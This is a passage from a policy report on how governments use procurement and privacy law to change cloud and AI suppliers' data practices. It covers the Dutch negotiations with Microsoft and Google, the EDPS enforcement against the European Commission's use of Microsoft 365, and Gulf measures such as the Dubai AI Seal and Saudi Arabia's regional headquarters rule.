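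The Commission can reply that it is dealing with a different danger. A foreign law can compel a company to hand over data or stop a service, and no contract with a European ministry can override that law. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how hard the US government can press one of its own suppliers. For a police database or a hospital network, who controls the supplier may well matter more than how it earns money. The Commission also has little faith in contract terms alone. According to its proposal, past privacy enforcement pushed suppliers towards tighter contracts, but this "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes" in Europe's dependence on foreign providers.

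Its measures of success include European providers' share of cloud revenue, the number of audited services and the value of public spending on sovereign cloud. None of them covers what suppliers do with customers' data.

To reach level 2, a foreign supplier such as an American company would need European staff, European support and safeguards that prevent its parent company from accessing customer data. This would be expensive, but the money would go toward a separate European edition, much like the government-only versions already sold in the United States. Irion expects level 2 to allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers, and the act as a whole to preserve the status quo.

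The European edition could still reach customers outside government. Private companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health could carry out the same risk assessments as public bodies, and the Commission could in some circumstances require them to. If many of those companies chose level 2 services, the limits on foreign access and AI training would protect far more data than governments hold. Customers outside Europe would still use the ordinary product.

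## Dutch government negotiations with Microsoft and Google

The Dutch central government negotiates with its largest software suppliers through a single office, SLM Rijk, so its ministries don't each have to bargain over template clauses. The office belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Security and covers about 300,000 workstations, including those of the tax authority, the police and the courts. Since 2018 it has persuaded Microsoft and Google to limit what they do with data about users of their office software. Both companies later offered related terms to customers outside the Netherlands, a spillover that the studies of American cities did not find.

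### Privacy assessments as a bargaining tool

SLM Rijk's main tool is the data protection impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires an organisation to carry one out before it uses personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. The assessment sets out which data the organisation and its suppliers collect and why, the risks to the people concerned, and ways to reduce those risks. If the organisation cannot resolve a high risk by itself, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

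The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A ministry is the controller for much of the data its staff produce at work. If it lets a supplier use that data for the supplier's own purposes, the ministry may itself be breaking the law. Its negotiators can therefore tell the supplier that the ministry is not free to accept the supplier's standard terms.

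SLM Rijk hires a consultancy, Privacy Company, to test the software and write the assessment. Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019) explains that each government body then needs to examine only its own use of the product. The supplier also faces one set of findings instead of dozens.

### Microsoft Office and its diagnostic data

On 7 November 2018 the ministry published an assessment of the diagnostic data in Microsoft Office, meaning the records Microsoft kept of how people used the software. According to Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, Word reported when someone pressed the backspace key several times, a sign that they were unsure of a spelling. When someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft could also collect the sentences before and after it. Office sent 23,000 to 25,000 types of event to Microsoft's servers,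 compared with at most 1,200 for Windows 10, and 20 to 30 teams of engineers worked with the data. Customers could not see the data or switch off its collection.

Microsoft used these records for seven stated purposes and any others it considered compatible. Some purposes, such as fixing bugs, were part of running the service, but Microsoft also used the records to develop new services, support machine learning and show users targeted recommendations. It was therefore monetising data that civil servants produced at work. It kept the data for between 30 days and 18 months, or longer if it saw a need. The assessment found eight high risks, and ministers later told parliament that the collection had breached the GDPR.

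Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan on 26 October, before the report came out. In December the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2018) told parliament that Microsoft would deliver changed products for testing by April 2019. If the products fell short, SLM Rijk could ask the data protection authority for enforcement. In the meantime, government bodies were to block the flow of data with temporary settings that Microsoft had supplied.

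In April Microsoft delivered the new version, which let administrators inspect the data and reduce it to a minimum. In May the two sides agreed contract terms for central government. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) reports that Microsoft would act only as a processor for its online services and would use the data for three purposes: to provide and improve the service, to keep it up to date and to keep it secure. Unless the customer asked, Microsoft also promised not to use the data for profiling, data analytics, market research, advertising or recommending Microsoft products that the customer had not bought.

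The government also secured annual audits of Microsoft's compliance. An independent auditor would have access to Microsoft's systems and facilities as well as its documents, and SLM Rijk would publish a summary.

The terms allow Microsoft to "improve" the service. If a buyer copied them for a chatbot, the developer might argue that this permission covers training a model on users' questions, so the contract should state whether it does.

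### From one contract to customers worldwide

In a July 2019 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2019) wrote that enterprise customers worldwide had received the improved products, while the new terms applied only to Dutch central government bodies under the joint contract. Cost probably explains much of this difference, since a second version of Office would have been far more expensive to maintain than a separate contract.

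On 18 November 2019, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, announced in *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* that the company would offer all commercial customers, public and private, the contractual changes it had developed with the Dutch ministry. Brill wrote that the only substantive differences from the Dutch terms concerned requests specific to the ministry, which Microsoft had adapted for a global customer base.

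The worldwide terms took effect in January 2020, but Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) described them as "explicitly not equal" to the Dutch ones. Microsoft's own announcement shows that it was only a processor for its online services under the Dutch contract, while the worldwide terms made it a controller for some administrative and operational uses, such as financial reporting and fighting cyberattacks. Microsoft presented this as accepting more responsibility, since a controller answers to regulators directly, but a controller also decides for itself how to use the data.

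Organisations that first bought Office 365 in 2020 received Microsoft's new privacy terms automatically, but existing customers had to negotiate an amendment, according to Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* (2019). The announcement did not cover consumer versions. SLM Rijk kept its own terms until it could compare them with the new ones.

Even the Dutch government had not obtained everything it wanted from Microsoft. In July 2019 Privacy Company found that at least three Office apps for iPhones sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk advised government staff not to use the mobile apps or the browser version. A year later, researchers found six high risks in those products. Among other things, Microsoft was sending personal data from the browser version to two outside companies,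 Optimizely and Giphy. Microsoft then promised measures to address all six.

### Google Workspace in ministries and schools

The Dutch government wanted an alternative to Microsoft, so SLM Rijk also had Google's office software assessed. The assessment, completed in June 2020, found ten high risks. Google already accepted that it was a processor for the content of emails and documents, at least in part, but considered itself the controller for diagnostic data. It listed 17 purposes for such data, including making recommendations and combining the data with information from other Google products. Google could change this list by rewriting its privacy notice.

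A first round of talks produced a partial agreement, described in Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021). Google limited its use of content to three purposes, accepted audits, and agreed not to use content or usage data from its core services for advertising, profiling, data analytics or market research. But it kept its role as controller for diagnostic data, offering only to "assess the feasibility" of changing that role in future, and eight of the ten high risks remained.

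On 15 February 2021 SLM Rijk asked the data protection authority for a formal consultation. The justice minister then told MPs that central government staff would no longer use Workspace, according to DutchNews.nl's *Google's schools software misses privacy safeguards, Dutch ministers say* (2021). Google replied that it never used customers' data or usage records to target advertisements. This did not address the main objection, that Google could still decide for itself to use the data for other purposes.

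Schools faced the same eight risks and had more at stake, because 52% of Dutch primary schools and 36% of secondary schools used Workspace. Two cooperatives negotiated for them: SURF, which serves universities and research institutes, and SIVON, which serves schools. They too asked the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice. Its *Advies* told schools and universities not to start or continue using the software while basic questions remained open. If the talks failed, institutions without adequate safeguards had to phase it out before the 2021/22 school year.

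The authority also objected to schools having to bargain for the GDPR's basic principles, writing that these exist to make negotiations over the level of protection unnecessary. But it did not rule on whether Google or the schools were right about who was the controller, and left them to settle that in the talks.

Google agreed to the main demands by early August, about ten weeks after the advice. According to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021), Google accepted the role of processor for diagnostic data and replaced its 17 changeable purposes with three fixed ones. This limited data monetisation and prevented Google from adding purposes by editing a notice. Google also promised to document what it collected, build a tool for inspecting it, and develop a version of its Chromebook laptops on which it would act as a processor. Until that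 version was ready, Google allowed itself to use children's browsing data from Chromebooks for 33 broad purposes, including behavioural advertising.

The terms covered both the free and paid versions, but only for institutions that signed the new privacy amendment. Google remained the controller for services such as YouTube and Maps, so schools had to block pupils from using them through school accounts.

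Google's other customers waited longer for the changes. Crandall (2022), in *Helping European education providers navigate privacy assessments*, credited the Dutch assessment with Google's plan to offer new commitments on diagnostic data more widely. Schoonis and Venables (2023), in *Google Workspace earns Dutch government's stamp of approval*, expected the changes to benefit Google's "broader global customer base" and planned to start offering the commitments later that year. Lee and Ravelomanantsoa (2024), in *Google Workspace offers a safer choice for EU public sector organizations*, reported that Google was still rolling them out in July 2024 and that they now covered Gemini, its AI assistant for Workspace. The Chromebook version started in the Netherlands and had by then reached several European countries. All three accounts come from Google employees, who had an interest in presenting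 a dispute with a regulator as a partnership, but the accounts agree with the Dutch reports about where the changes began.

SLM Rijk later had Privacy Company check whether Google had kept its promises to central government. In *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) concluded that Google had removed or reduced the nine high risks listed in a June 2021 assessment. They also found five new uses of data that could create high risks and raised them with Google.

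### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2024, SLM Rijk and SURF applied the same method to generative AI when they assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams that drafts and summarises text using an organisation's own files. The assessment found four high risks, most of them caused by Microsoft's failure to explain what it did with personal data. For example, people could not get a full account of the data Microsoft held about them, and organisations had too little control over the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service.

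SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo of 18 December, concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though small, controlled pilots could continue. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments by then, despite repeated contacts. SLM Rijk had also begun a wider assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights but stopped because the standard Dutch method did not suit a general-purpose AI tool.

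SURF advised schools and universities against using Copilot for the time being, but was ready to withdraw that advice if Microsoft dealt with the four risks, Computable reported. In a reply signed by its technology chief, Holeček, Microsoft set a deadline of 4 April 2025 for a list of commitments. Microsoft said it met the deadline with changes in four areas: how long it kept diagnostic data, how it answered people's requests for their own data, what it published about its data collection, and the accuracy of Copilot's output. It also said it had made the changes in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers, according to de Ranitz in *Microsoft Update*.

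In September 2025 SURF dropped its general advice against Copilot and recommended caution instead. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found two medium and nine low risks. One medium risk was that Copilot produced false or incomplete information about people, and the other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage records (without direct identifiers such as names) for 18 months.

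Accuracy is harder to negotiate than data collection because a supplier can't simply promise that its model will stop making mistakes. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes a test in which Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft promised interface changes to encourage users to check answers but had not yet introduced them. It had also added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their messages, but had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose.

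The advice was the same in May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of a new assessment, in which both medium risks remained. Microsoft argues that keeping the data for 18 months complies with the GDPR and that users are responsible for checking Copilot's answers. The Dutch negotiators thus obtained better explanations of how Microsoft handled the data, but not a shorter retention period. In 2018, Privacy Company had already criticised Microsoft for keeping Office diagnostic data for up to 18 months or longer.

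### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took a different approach. In May 2021 it began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, according to its *European Commission's use of M365 infringes data protection rules for EU institutions* (2024). The investigation followed a ruling by the EU's highest court that struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

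On 8 March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission had broken the data protection rules for EU institutions. It ordered the Commission to make its use of Microsoft 365 comply with the law by 9 December, and to suspend the resulting data flows to Microsoft and its partners outside the EU, as ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use* reported. Because the orders were addressed to the Commission, Microsoft had to help it comply or risk losing it as a customer.

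The Commission challenged the decision in court rather than using it as a bargaining opportunity, and Microsoft challenged it too, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. The Commission still submitted a compliance report on 6 December 2024, three days before the deadline. After further talks and extra measures by the Commission and Microsoft, the EDPS closed the case in a letter of 11 July 2025 (EDPS, 2025).

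The Commission had by then specified which personal data it processed in Microsoft 365 and for what purposes. MLex's *Microsoft 365 data protection breaches remedied, EU privacy watchdog closes probe* (2025) also mentions changes to contracts and technology, including new limits on international transfers. As described, these contract-level changes protected the Commission's own data. They show that a regulator can change a supplier's terms even when the buyer resists, although this took four years from the start of the investigation.

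### Buying power, enforcement or publicity

The Dutch negotiators combined large purchases, legal risk and public reports, so it is hard to tell which of the three influenced the suppliers. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Main cause | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buying power | The best terms go to customers that spend the most | Google gave schools on its free version the same main terms as paying ones |
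| Enforcement | Suppliers concede after a regulator acts, mainly where EU law applies | Google conceded within ten weeks, but Microsoft extended its terms worldwide |
| Publicity | Suppliers concede after press coverage | Microsoft agreed to its first plan before the report and the press coverage |

Microsoft's sales to the Dutch state were too small to explain much of its response by themselves. At a hypothetical €300 a year for each of the 300,000 workstations, they would have totaled €90 million, or less than 0.1% of Microsoft's revenue of about $126 billion in its 2019 financial year. The legal risk was much larger, because the same privacy law applies to customers throughout the EU. If Dutch ministries could not lawfully use Office, a German bank might conclude the same about its own contract.

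Enforcement best explains Google's change of position. During months of talks, Google had refused to become a processor for diagnostic data, but it agreed soon after the authority told schools to prepare to leave. That advice also put demand at risk, because about half the country's primary schools used Google. Some institutions were leaving anyway. In a July 2021 survey cited in the *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (2021), one university and three universities of applied sciences expected to stop using Workspace completely by the end of the year.

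The cause of Microsoft's worldwide offer is less clear. Microsoft credited its customers, but the EDPS had been investigating its contracts with EU institutions since April 2019 and had reported "serious concerns" in October, according to Agence Europe's *EDPS welcomes update of Microsoft's privacy policy*. Microsoft announced the offer within weeks. EU enforcement alone does not explain why Microsoft included customers outside Europe. One standard contract is simpler to manage than several, and Microsoft advertised that no other major cloud provider offered such terms. Such benefits are part of the wider gain in the supplier's inequality.

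Publicity may have influenced Microsoft even before the press wrote about Office, if Microsoft expected the ministry to publish its findings. Suppliers could also benefit from publicity if the result was good. Google called its clearance a "stamp of approval", and Microsoft now promotes Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full assessment of this kind.

Comparing the Dutch government with other buyers would separate the causes better. If a large European company obtained the same terms in private, publicity was probably unnecessary. If a government of similar size outside the EU obtained them without a comparable privacy law, enforcement was probably unnecessary. The Dutch could also test their buying power by asking for something the GDPR does not require, such as a year's notice before Microsoft replaces the model behind Copilot.

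### What other buyers could copy

Pooled demand is the easiest part of the Dutch approach to copy. SLM Rijk put its terms in an amendment to the government's main agreement with Microsoft, so they applied automatically to every organisation ordering under it, and lower-level contracts could not change them. SURF and SIVON did similar work for schools, few of which could have analysed Google's data collection or negotiated with the company on their own.

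Testing requires specialists, but other buyers can reuse the published results. For the Copilot assessment, Privacy Company intercepted the traffic between users' computers and Microsoft and found 208 types of diagnostic event, which it could compare with Microsoft's documentation. But Copilot has to send users' questions to Microsoft's servers to work, and intercepting that traffic can't show what Microsoft does with the questions afterwards. A buyer needs audit rights like those in the Dutch contract to check that.

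A threat to stop using a product is most credible before staff depend on it. SURF could advise against Copilot with little disruption to most institutions, whereas schools would have had to replace Google's software over a summer holiday, after a year of online teaching. The Dutch government also took steps short of dropping the products. It blocked Office's diagnostic data, told staff to avoid the mobile apps and limited Copilot to pilots. A buyer can't use a cloud chatbot without sending it data, but it can restrict which staff use the chatbot and for what.

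The legal duty behind the Dutch threat is harder to reproduce outside Europe. American cities have no equivalent of the GDPR, but they can make their own AI reviews binding on every department, and at least one has done so. European companies already have the same duty as Dutch ministries, and Privacy Company advised them to negotiate through trade associations and take unresolved risks to their regulator.

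Buyers also have to keep checking the terms. In May 2026 Microsoft cut the notice period in its standard data protection agreement from six months to 30 days for new AI subcontractors with access to customers' data, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026).

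## Gulf states: supplier seals and headquarters rules

Dubai and Saudi Arabia have used government purchasing mainly to attract companies and skilled jobs, whereas the Dutch government used it to change what suppliers did with data. Dubai tells its government bodies to buy AI services from companies that hold a local certificate, the Dubai AI Seal. Saudi Arabia restricts government contracts with foreign companies that have no regional headquarters in the kingdom. The Saudi rule is the clearest evidence from the Gulf that a public buyer can influence corporate decisions, although it concerns where a company puts its managers rather than how it earns money.

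### The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, launched its AI Seal on 20 January 2025. Companies need the seal to be partners in "UAE and Dubai government projects", according to Dubai Protocol Department's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (2025). The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) reports that the emirate's finance department reminded government bodies that October to use the scheme.

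It is unclear how binding Dubai's seal policy is. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*, Dubai Finance "urged" government bodies to limit AI service and consultancy contracts to seal holders, but also told them to inform suppliers of the "requirement". It cited a 2020 law that reserves government contracts for companies licensed and registered in the UAE. As Dubai Finance describes it, the law requires a licence but not a seal, so a licensed company turned away for lacking a seal might have grounds to object.

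Companies that operate legally in Dubai can apply for free through an online form. The centre classifies them by their business activities, such as consulting, development, infrastructure and integration. Approved companies receive a serial number that buyers can check on the centre's website. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, foreign companies can apparently qualify if they have a Dubai licence, since the application form lets them give a head office elsewhere.

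The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence ranks companies in six tiers, rising from E to A, with S at the top. According to its *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), the tiers "reflect the level of economic contribution", with S for the companies that contribute most to Dubai's AI economy. The published criteria include a company's activities, number of AI specialists, current and future projects, and partnerships. Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* also lists the maturity of a company's products and its research in the UAE.

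None of these criteria covers data monetisation, audit access or stable policies. A company with 300 engineers in Dubai that trains its models on customers' files could rank above a five-person company that never trains on them and lets customers inspect its logs. Officials nevertheless present the seal as a sign of good conduct. Abdulrahman Saleh Al Saleh, who heads the finance department, said that requiring it directs spending towards companies with the highest standards of "efficiency, governance, and innovation".

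The seal is better suited to the narrower purpose of screening out companies that only pretend to sell AI. The centre wants to protect buyers from "AI washing", the practice of marketing ordinary software or human labour as AI. The National gives the example of a shopping app. US prosecutors accused its founder of using workers in the Philippines and Romania to do what he claimed AI did. A check on staff and projects could catch such a company. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the idea was right but would lose its value if certification became "a box-ticking exercise".

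By May 2025, 325 companies had applied for the seal, according to Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. Dubai does not appear to have published how many applicants were accepted or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the scheme is. It was still running in October 2026, when *Is your Dubai AI business certified?* (Nayeem, 2026) described it as a way to gain access to government contracts. Those contracts are becoming more common. TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026) reports more than 90 AI applications in use across 20 Dubai government bodies.

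Dubai also uses procurement to pursue economic goals outside AI. A 2016 law requires government departments, and entities in which the government owns at least 25%, to give 10% of their procurement to members of Dubai SME, the emirate's agency for small businesses. Government entities awarded these companies more than AED1.03 billion (about $280 million) in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai SME enables Emirati Supplier Programme members*. The AI seal, with its tiers for economic contribution, continues this policy.

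### Saudi Arabia's headquarters rule

Saudi Arabia goes beyond requiring a form by restricting government agencies' contracts with companies that have no regional headquarters. Service économique de Riyad's *Contrôle des agences gouvernementales contractant avec des entreprises sans siège régional* (2023), a French embassy note, dates the cabinet's decision to 27 December 2022. The rule took effect on 1 January 2024, so companies had just over a year to prepare.

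Saudi Arabia's regional headquarters rule applies to ministries, public bodies and independent agencies, including those outside the ordinary procurement law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia Regional Headquarters Programme* (2023). The rule also covers a foreign company's "related parties", which Deloitte's *Contracting regulations for companies with no Regional Headquarters in KSA* defines as its agents, distributors, suppliers and providers of goods or services. A cloud company without a regional headquarters would therefore face the same restrictions if it bid through a distributor.

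A company without a Saudi headquarters can still win government work in five situations.

| Situation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Small purchase | Estimated value of no more than SAR 1 million (about $266,000) |
| Work abroad | The supplier does the work outside the kingdom |
| No real competition | There is only one technically acceptable bid |
| Much cheaper bid | The bid is among the best technically and at least 25% cheaper than the second-best |
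| Special approval | A committee under the finance ministry agrees, for a project or a fixed period |

The small-purchase exemption leaves most spending within the rule. In the second quarter of 2026 the government launched about 8,600 tenders worth SAR 63 billion under its local-content rules, which favour Saudi goods and labour, according to Arab News' *Saudi government tenders under local content rules hit $16.8bn in Q2* (2026). The average tender was worth SAR 7.3 million, more than seven times the threshold. The figures cover all industries, and AI probably accounts for only a small part.

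The exemption for a single acceptable bid matters more for advanced AI. If only one developer's model can do what an agency needs, the agency can buy it without asking the developer to relocate staff. The rule therefore puts the least pressure on the suppliers that are hardest to replace.

Saudi Arabia's exemptions for small purchases and single bids predate the reports from several outlets in early 2026 that it had relaxed the rule. Clyde & Co listed both exemptions in January 2023, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia allows contracting exceptions for firms without regional HQ* traces the 25% price test to the original rule as well. Semafor's *Saudi relaxes rules for foreign companies to establish headquarters in the country* (2026) described exemptions for small, technical or low-cost projects as having come into effect at the end of 2025. The clearest change was in how agencies request exemptions.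 According to Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, the procurement authority told agencies that they could request special approval through Etimad, the government's online purchasing platform, and had to do so before opening a tender. This makes exemptions easier to request, though the committee still has to grant them.

### What a headquarters costs

A regional headquarters must be a separate legal entity with a physical office, and must act as the "center of administrative power" for the region, according to Mayer Brown's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia launches Regional Headquarters Program* (2023). The parent company must operate in at least two countries besides Saudi Arabia and its home country. The headquarters must hire at least 15 full-time employees in its first year, including three senior executives (DLA Piper, 2024). The licence costs only SAR 2,000 a year, plus a first-year subscription of SAR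 10,000 for the investment ministry's services.

The headquarters is not allowed to run commercial operations, so a company that wants to sell to the government also needs another entity to make the sales. Most of the expense is therefore for staff who bring in no revenue directly. At a hypothetical average of SAR 600,000 each, 15 employees would cost SAR 9 million ($2.4 million) a year.

A company that refuses to open a headquarters could still bid for contracts under the 25% price exemption. On contracts worth SAR 36 million a year, a 25% discount would cost SAR 9 million, the same as the headquarters. Above SAR 36 million in contracts, the headquarters is cheaper, even before counting the contracts that a discounted bid would lose. A large cloud company could easily exceed that contract value, while a start-up with one Saudi customer might not.

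The headquarters is much cheaper than a company-wide promise about data. Take the earlier invented supplier, with $1 billion in sales and a 40% margin. If the Saudi government accounted for 5% of its sales, the margin on those sales would be $20 million. After paying $2.4 million for a headquarters, the supplier would be $17.6 million better off than if it had refused. A promise not to monetise any customer's data would leave it $32 million worse off than refusing, because it would lose $57 million in income from private customers' data and gain only $25 million, after compliance costs, from government sales and new private customers. Unlike the cost of a headquarters, the cost of a promise that covers every customer rises with the supplier's sales elsewhere.

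### Real offices and paper compliance

More than 700 international companies had set up regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia by January 2026, according to its government. If each had met the minimum of 15 employees, together they would have had at least 10,500 staff. The big cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft had licences by early January 2024, days after the rule took effect.

Companies were still registering regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia in 2026. Deutsche Bank's licence in July gave it access to major government and state-linked contracts, and the bank said its Riyadh office would oversee strategic decisions and corporate functions across the Middle East (Arab News, *Deutsche Bank gains new Saudi license in push to expand*, 2026). BNP Paribas registered a headquarters in August (Arab News, *BNP Paribas gets Saudi registration for regional headquarters*, 2026).

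These companies might have expanded in Saudi Arabia anyway, because the kingdom was spending heavily and has the region's largest economy. The number of headquarters therefore doesn't show whether they came because of the rule or the market. Visa's response is better evidence. Semafor reports that Visa split its Gulf headquarters into two territories, with head offices in Dubai and Riyadh. If Visa had only wanted to be closer to its Saudi customers, it could have opened a larger sales office there. Its decision to divide its regional management suggests that the requirement itself made a difference.

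Visa's case also shows the limits of the rule, because the company met a demand for a Saudi headquarters while keeping its headquarters in Dubai. A multinational could go further and give its Riyadh executives impressive titles while colleagues in Dubai or London kept making the decisions. The minimum of fifteen employees does little to prevent this at a company with tens of thousands.

Saudi officials seem to have recognised the problem. According to PwC's *Draft RHQ Rules*, draft rules from 2025 would make the headquarters the highest executive, administrative and strategic authority for at least the Middle East and North Africa. The headquarters' employees would have to work for it permanently. Executives in charge of its main activities would have to be its own employees, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia Moves to Formalize Regional Headquarters Rules* (2025) notes, so a company could no longer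 fill those posts with managers employed by another office.

The draft would also give companies a year to start the mandatory activities, up from the six months listed in Mondaq's *Regional Headquarters Licenses in Saudi Arabia*. The stricter terms would apply to companies of every size, which DGA Group expects to be a particular burden for small companies and start-ups. An AI start-up with 40 employees would have to place more than a third of them in Saudi Arabia to meet the current staffing minimum.

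An inspector can visit an office, check work permits and count staff. It is harder to verify that the Riyadh office really runs a company's regional business, because officials would need to see who approves budgets, sets prices and hires country managers. A promise not to train on customers' data is similarly hard to check because the evidence is inside the company. The Saudi rule probably produced so much visible compliance partly because its requirements were easy to observe.

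The two Gulf instruments make rather different demands on a foreign AI supplier.

| | Dubai AI Seal | Saudi headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | A local licence and certificate | A regional headquarters with at least 15 staff |
| Legal force | Described as both advice and a requirement | Binding, with exemptions |
| What officials examine | AI activity and contribution to Dubai's economy | Presence and authority within the company |
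| Reported response | 325 applicants by May 2025 | More than 700 headquarters by January 2026 |
| Promises about data, audits or stability | None in the published criteria | None |

A European or American buyer could not simply copy the Saudi rule, because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement bars its parties from demanding local investment in return for contracts. Trade obligations might matter in Saudi Arabia too. Its cabinet told the ministries drafting the detailed standards to respect the kingdom's international commitments, according to The Law Firm of Hazim Al Madani's *Approval of Government Agencies' Contracting Controls with Companies and Related Parties*.

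### Data, audits and stable terms

The UAE's federal government may get some protection from how it runs AI. On 25 November 2026 its cabinet approved FedAI, a platform that lets federal bodies develop and run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The government wants such agents to handle half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. It also aims to run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

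Two days later the government named the first 17 suppliers. *حمدان بن محمد* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists international companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere, and local ones such as G42, Etisalat and du. Federal bodies will find approved suppliers, available products and technical requirements in a single portal. The platform also offers sovereign hosting of open models, which means running them on infrastructure the UAE controls.

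A ministry that uses sovereign hosting can stop the developer from seeing its prompts or changing its model, without relying on the developer's promises. An American reseller that runs an open-weight model itself can do the same. But the ministry still cannot find out what the developer trained the model on unless the developer publishes that information or allows an audit.

Governments need more protection in the contract when they buy closed models. A supplier could install its model in a government data centre and still collect records of how officials use it, as Microsoft did with Office. It could also replace the model or raise the price. Neither Al Bayan nor Gokulan mentions terms on training, audits or notice of changes. The portal would be a convenient place to set such terms, because a listing condition could apply to every federal body that buys through it.

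Al Bayan also presents FedAI as a governed alternative to the tools that officials find online. Staff at American agencies use unapproved AI too, and an approved tool helps only if they prefer it to their personal accounts.

Saudi agencies sort government data into four classes, from public to top secret. Classification and data-residency rules determine who may handle a file and where a supplier may store it. These rules can keep a ministry's documents out of foreign data centres, but restricting location alone does not limit how a supplier uses them. A developer with servers in Riyadh could train a model on the documents there and sell it worldwide. To prevent this, the ministry would also have to restrict what the supplier may use the data for. European sovereignty criteria also address this problem only partly.

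The Saudi Data and AI Authority comes closer to judging conduct by awarding ethics badges to organisations that apply its AI principles, which include privacy, transparency and accountability. The badges are voluntary and recognise good practice in general. They would become a purchasing lever if agencies refused suppliers without one or gave badge holders extra points. Even then, a ministry could not tell from a badge for "transparency" whether it could send an auditor to the developer's offices.

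Other Gulf governments have used guidance. Bahrain agreed in 2019 to pilot AI procurement guidelines from the World Economic Forum, and Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on the secure use of AI in 2024. These guidelines can help an official write a better tender, but they bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract.

The contracts may be stricter than the public announcements. A Gulf ministry could have obtained a complete ban on training with its data, or an annual audit, without announcing it. GSA published its clause and the Dutch government published its assessments of Microsoft and Google, so outsiders could compare successive versions and see what the suppliers had conceded. Announcements of Gulf partnerships usually give only the names of the companies and the aims of the project, so researchers who have nothing else cannot tell what the suppliers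 promised.

Secrecy also makes it less likely that the terms of one contract will spread to others. A bank in Dubai cannot ask for the terms its government received if it does not know them. The supplier can therefore agree to a strict clause for one ministry with little risk that other customers will demand it.

### The state as customer and shareholder

Gulf governments also own or invest in many of the companies they buy from. Two of the FedAI partners, Etisalat and du, are state-controlled telecoms companies, and a third, Moro Hub, belongs to Dubai's public electricity and water utility. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund backs G42, a local technology group in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. MGX, an investment company founded by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI the same year. Abu Dhabi's government has since begun a project with OpenAI to speed up public services.

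Ownership can strengthen a public buyer's position. A controlling shareholder can appoint directors and ask for a company-wide change that no single procurement contract could secure. A small stake gives much less influence, and an investor with 1% of a developer may get regular financial reports but no say over how the developer trains its models. A government that supplies land, electricity or capital for a data centre can also attach conditions to them, and the developer may care more about those resources than about a contract for a ministry's chatbot.

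A state that owns shares in its supplier has less reason to ask for commitments that reduce the supplier's income. Suppose it owns 60% of a supplier that earns $50 million a year from customers' data. If the state made the supplier stop, its share of the lost income would be $30 million a year. Banning only the use of government data would protect its ministries at a much lower cost. Shareholding therefore gives the state a financial reason to prefer a contract-level commitment, even when it has the power to impose a company-wide one.

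Audit access is also more sensitive when the buyer owns a competitor. A foreign developer might worry that if government auditors examine its model, its methods will reach a state-owned AI company. The government could reduce that fear by using an independent auditor and limiting what the auditor may pass on. American suppliers had a similar but milder concern that public-records requests would expose their answers to rivals.

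A large investment can also make a government's threat to drop a developer's products less believable. If the government has spent billions on the developer, or on a data centre built for the developer, carrying out the threat would hurt its own investment. The developer can therefore refuse a difficult term with less fear of losing the contract.

These overlapping interests make it hard to say why a company moved. An American AI company that opens an office in Abu Dhabi may want government contracts, but it may also want capital, cheap energy or permission to build. The Saudi headquarters rule is easier to assess because the requirement and the contracts lost by refusing are explicit. Even there, a company with Saudi investors might open a Riyadh headquarters to please them.

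## Evidence from green building, energy labels and software standards

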